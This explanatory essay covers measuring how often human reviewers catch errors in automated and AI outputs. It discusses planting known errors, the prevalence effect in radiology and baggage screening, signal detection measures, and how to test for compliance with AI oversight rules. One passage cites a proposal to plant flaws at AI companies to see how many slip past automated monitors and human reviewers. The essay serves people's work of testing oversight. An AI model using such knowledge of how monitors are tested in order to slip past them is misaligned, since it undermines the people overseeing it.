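An office that knows its system's error rate and how often reviewers override it still can't calculate the share of errors they catch, because some overrides may change correct outputs. It can calculate an upper limit. If reviewers override 1% of outputs and the system is wrong 5% of the time, they catch at most a fifth of the errors.

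To measure the detection rate, the office needs cases where it knows the right answer. Experts could recheck a random sample, as in the elusion test, but if the system is wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 cases will contain only about ten errors. Planting known errors produces enough of them much faster.

### Planting errors in real work

The planted errors have to resemble the ones the system really makes. An employer could start with faults it has already found, such as garbled scans, and reproduce them in new files. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a commercial test of AI skills whose developers plant errors in AI-written drafts. They use two kinds that earlier studies found common in machine-written summaries: claims that the source doesn't support, and omissions of relevant content. When they told the AI to state a falsehood, it refused and sometimes explained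 why, which revealed the test, so code now inserts the errors after the AI has replied. The test can also include true but surprising statements, so that someone who objects to anything odd will raise false alarms.

A reviewer's own AI assistant may find the planted errors. When the developers gave the AI a flawed draft and its source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A reviewer could therefore pass such a test by pasting both documents into the assistant, without noticing any errors.

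The next step is to insert the errors without warning the reviewers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, did this with radiologists reading mammograms at a large American hospital. The radiologists weren't reviewing a system's recommendations, but the procedure would be much the same. The researchers chose 50 mammograms from women with biopsy-confirmed cancer and 50 from women with no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. They added these to the normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case.

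A planted case must not affect a real person. Evans and colleagues gave the scans fictitious names and identity numbers and kept the results out of the official reports. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned then that the case was planted. All the radiologists had agreed to take part, and the hospital's ethics board had approved the study.

Rankings need extra care because an invented applicant on a shortlist of 20 takes a real applicant's place. The employer would have to extend the shortlist to 21 and remove the invented applicant before inviting anyone to interview.

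The last step is to calculate the detection and false alarm rates. The radiologists caught 35 of the 50 cancers (70%) and raised false alarms on ten of the 50 normal scans (20%).

An employer should also plant some errors where reviewers may not look. If it plants a suitable applicant in 140th place and nobody opens the file, the error was missed because of the employer's cutoff, not because a reviewer misjudged the file. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes a similar test of the whole process at AI companies, to measure the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers.

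### How many planted errors are enough

The margin of error for a detection rate p, measured with n planted errors, is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If reviewers catch 70% of about 81 planted errors, the employer can be 95% confident that the true rate is between about 60% and 80%, a margin of 10 percentage points. With the 50 cancers in the mammogram study, the margin would be about 13 points. A margin of 5 points would require about 323 planted errors.

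The formula treats each planted error as separate evidence, so 81 copies of the same garbled scan would not be enough. An employer needs about 81 planted errors of each kind to measure a separate rate for each kind, and about 81 per person to rate reviewers individually. At one planted error per 100 cases, a reviewer who handles 60 cases a day would take 135 working days to see 81. Ten such reviewers would see 81 between them in under three weeks.

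To measure the false alarm rate, the employer needs a separate sample of outputs it knows are correct. This rate is usually lower than the catch rate, so a useful estimate needs a smaller margin of error. Measuring a false alarm rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 correct outputs.

### Planted weapons and innocent faces

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners with fictitious images of threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, Threat Image Projection, which adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the image learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

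The projected image tests only the person at the screen, not whether the machine would have produced a clear image of a real weapon.

An agency could instead add people known to be innocent to the candidate lists from its face searches. Police line-ups already include such people, who are called fillers. Anyone who picks a filler has certainly made a mistake, so the agency could count false identifications without first establishing who committed the crime. The earlier experiment in which 74% of participants identified an innocent man in effect used a list made entirely of fillers.

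Suppose each list has five candidates from the software and five fillers who look equally like the person in the image. If reviewers pick a filler on 4% of lists, they are probably also picking an innocent person from the software's candidates on up to 4% of lists. The agency would need to keep a separate record of who the fillers are and check it before acting on any identification.

The hard part is finding fillers who look similar enough. The software may have searched millions of photos for the closest resemblance, so ordinary fillers would be too easy to reject. Letting the software choose the fillers may not solve this. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) found only a moderate correlation between people's and software's ratings of how alike two faces were. They warned that software-chosen fillers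 could make line-ups unfair. Fillers also can't measure missed matches. To measure those, an agency has to plant a second photo of someone whose identity it knows.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Nine months after the mammogram test ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans again in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half of the scans in this session showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% of the same cancers in their everyday work. Of the 15 cancers missed before, all six radiologists found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one radiologist.

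This is an example of the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. Misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of bags containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect may be larger for very rare items. Players of a screening game found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

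The mammogram study does not prove that rarity caused the extra misses, because the radiologists also knew that the second session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that people would, if anything, try harder with what seemed to be real patients.

Some misses in laboratory searches may be hasty clicks. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. An undo button is therefore easy to try, though it would probably help radiologists less because they have to write a report. Becker and colleagues list other remedies that did not eliminate the effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at.

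The effect also occurs when people compare faces, a task closer to reviewing a system's output. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

In their own experiments, Mueller and colleagues tested how people use accurate software when mismatches are rare. They kept mismatches at 10% throughout, so they did not measure the effect of rarity. Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, first alone and then with the software's output. One group saw a similarity score for each pair, while the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". The software was right about every pair, and the researchers told both groups that it had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

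The software improved both groups' accuracy by about the same amount, but nobody got every pair right, so everyone overrode some correct outputs. People who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and therefore missed more mismatches. However, the verdict may not have caused this bias. In a third experiment, people who saw no software output leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict group did in its unaided answers. It seems more likely that people expect a match because mismatches are rare, and that the similarity score partly counteracts this.

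### When the test changes the result

If planting errors makes them more common, reviewers may catch a larger share of them than they would in everyday work. A hospital that relied on the laboratory session would have reported a detection rate of 88%, when the everyday rate was 70%.

Becker and colleagues showed that planted targets can also improve the detection of real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T on one screen in ten. For some students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained a T, raising the overall share to 25%, and gave feedback after each extra screen. These students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens without raising more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that they improved because Ts seemed more common, not because of the feedback.

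Planting errors permanently may therefore improve reviewers' performance, but an employer that plants them for only a month will probably overstate how well its reviewers do for the rest of the year. Improvement is also not guaranteed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people check each scan.

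The choice of errors matters too. When students searched for two letters, planting one letter more often mainly helped them find that letter. If an employer plants only garbled scans, its reviewers may get good at spotting those but remain poor at spotting misread degrees. Reviewers may also behave differently if they suspect a test, which is one reason Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how well reviewers detect real errors.

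The safest approach is to plant a variety of errors at a low rate and wait longer for the result. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, even one planted error per 100 cases roughly doubles the errors reviewers see.

### Separating skill from readiness to override

With both rates, an employer can calculate sensitivity and response bias, the two quantities that Langer and colleagues borrow from signal detection theory. The usual formulas are:

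d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, or d′, is zero for people who override at random, like those in the second office. The criterion, c, is higher for people who are more reluctant to override.

Suppose an employer measures three times how many errors its reviewers catch: at the start, after warning them to be stricter, and after replacing the warning with training on the system's typical faults.

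| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 5% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| After the warning | 74% | 16% | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| After the training | 74% | 5% | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The warning and the training raised the detection rate equally, but only the training raised d′, which measures how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones. The warning just made reviewers more willing to override. On 1,000 outputs that include 50 errors, either would produce 12 more corrections, but the warning would also produce about 105 more wrong overrides.

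How readily reviewers should override depends on how common errors are and how much harm each mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, which in simplified form is:

β = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (harm of a wrong override ÷ harm of a missed error)

Reviewers should override when the evidence they see is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If 5% of outputs are wrong, and a missed error and a wrong override do equal harm, β is 19. Before the warning, the reviewers in the table used a threshold of about 4, so they were already overriding too readily, and the warning lowered their threshold to about 1.3. If a missed error did ten times as much harm as a wrong override, β would be 1.9, and the warning would have been an improvement.

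It can be right to override less when errors are rare. Evans and colleagues similarly think the prevalence effect is usually sensible but may be harmful in cancer screening. Their radiologists' rates imply that c was about 0.16 in everyday work and −0.28 in the laboratory, which means the radiologists were more willing to report cancer in the laboratory. Sensitivity also seems to have been higher there (1.8 compared with 1.4), but there were so few cases that the difference could be due to chance.

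Overall accuracy can hide such changes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two designs for an AI tool can result in equal performance but affect people's thresholds differently. However, d′ and c are rough measures when there are few planted errors. If reviewers catch all of them, the formulas give an infinite d′, so researchers adjust the rate slightly. Mueller and colleagues' method would treat 20 catches out of 20 as 19.5 out of 20.

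Planted errors can't test reviewers where there is no agreed right answer, or where a small bias shows only across hundreds of shortlists.

### Checklists or experiments

A regulator could ask for this kind of evidence or accept something simpler. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper about rules such as Article 14 of the AI Act, describes options ranging from checklists to experiments.

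An auditor using a checklist would confirm that reviewers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but both employers described earlier would pass, even though one's trained reviewers corrected eight errors in ten and the other's corrected one in ten. The paper also points out that auditors could add items to a checklist indefinitely, such as requirements about reviewers' skills or the maximum length of a shift.

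In an experiment, reviewers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they detected wrong outputs and overrode them correctly. A company could also compare different designs, such as two kinds of explanation. Such experiments test what the law is meant to achieve, but they require specialists in research with human participants, and their results may not hold in another workplace. Nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the test, or whether a software update or new staff should trigger one.

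The paper suggests combining the two, for example by requiring an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The employer whose reviewers catch one error in ten could tick every box and never have to run the experiment. It would be better to require a small planted-error test from every employer and save the full experiment for those who do badly, although small firms would need help to run even the small test.

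According to the paper, almost any arrangement could count as compliant without concrete standards, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards. Uncertainty about the rules may also discourage small businesses from using AI at all.

### Whether one test predicts later behaviour

Many of the experiments described earlier lasted a single session, but a recruiter may use the same software for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes with use. Over time, reviewers might rely on the software too much, start ignoring it, or learn when to trust it.

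Wang and Baiocchi define four effects. Suppose that, in the sixth month of a trial, recruiters who have never had the software get 70% of decisions right. Those using it for the first time get 78% right, those who have used it since the start get 72%, and those who used it from the start but have just lost it get 66%.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use, compared with no use | +8 points |
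| Habituation | Long use, compared with first use | −6 points |
| Global | Long use, compared with no use | +2 points |
| Skilling | After losing the software, compared with no use | −4 points |

A one-day experiment would show the 8-point gain but not that three-quarters of it later disappears. It also wouldn't show the loss of skill, and a recruiter who has become worse at judging applicants alone is less able to notice when the software is wrong.

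Many trials decide at random, case by case, whether to show reviewers the software's output. If reviewers change as they use the software, these trials give a biased estimate of the effect of having it for every case rather than none. For example, a recruiter who sees the output in half of the cases gets only about half the exposure of one who always sees it, so any growing over-reliance will look smaller than it would be in normal use. Randomly giving some recruiters the software for every case and others for none avoids this bias, but it can't separate the software's immediate effect from the effect of getting used to it.

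Wang and Baiocchi instead propose a trial in which some people always have the software, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. This design makes the estimates less precise because fewer people contribute to each comparison. A trial with five periods needs at least ten people to have one on each schedule, and many more to produce a useful result.

They support this design with mathematics and simulations, which show how a trial can mislead if people change, but not how much reviewers actually change. In one trial they mention, researchers tested whether a judge's earlier cases affected later ones and found no effect, though the test may have been too weak to detect one. An office too small for such a trial could still plant a few errors every month and watch for a fall in the detection rate. A fall would be a reason to investigate, though it would not show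 whether the cause was habit, harder cases or a change of staff.
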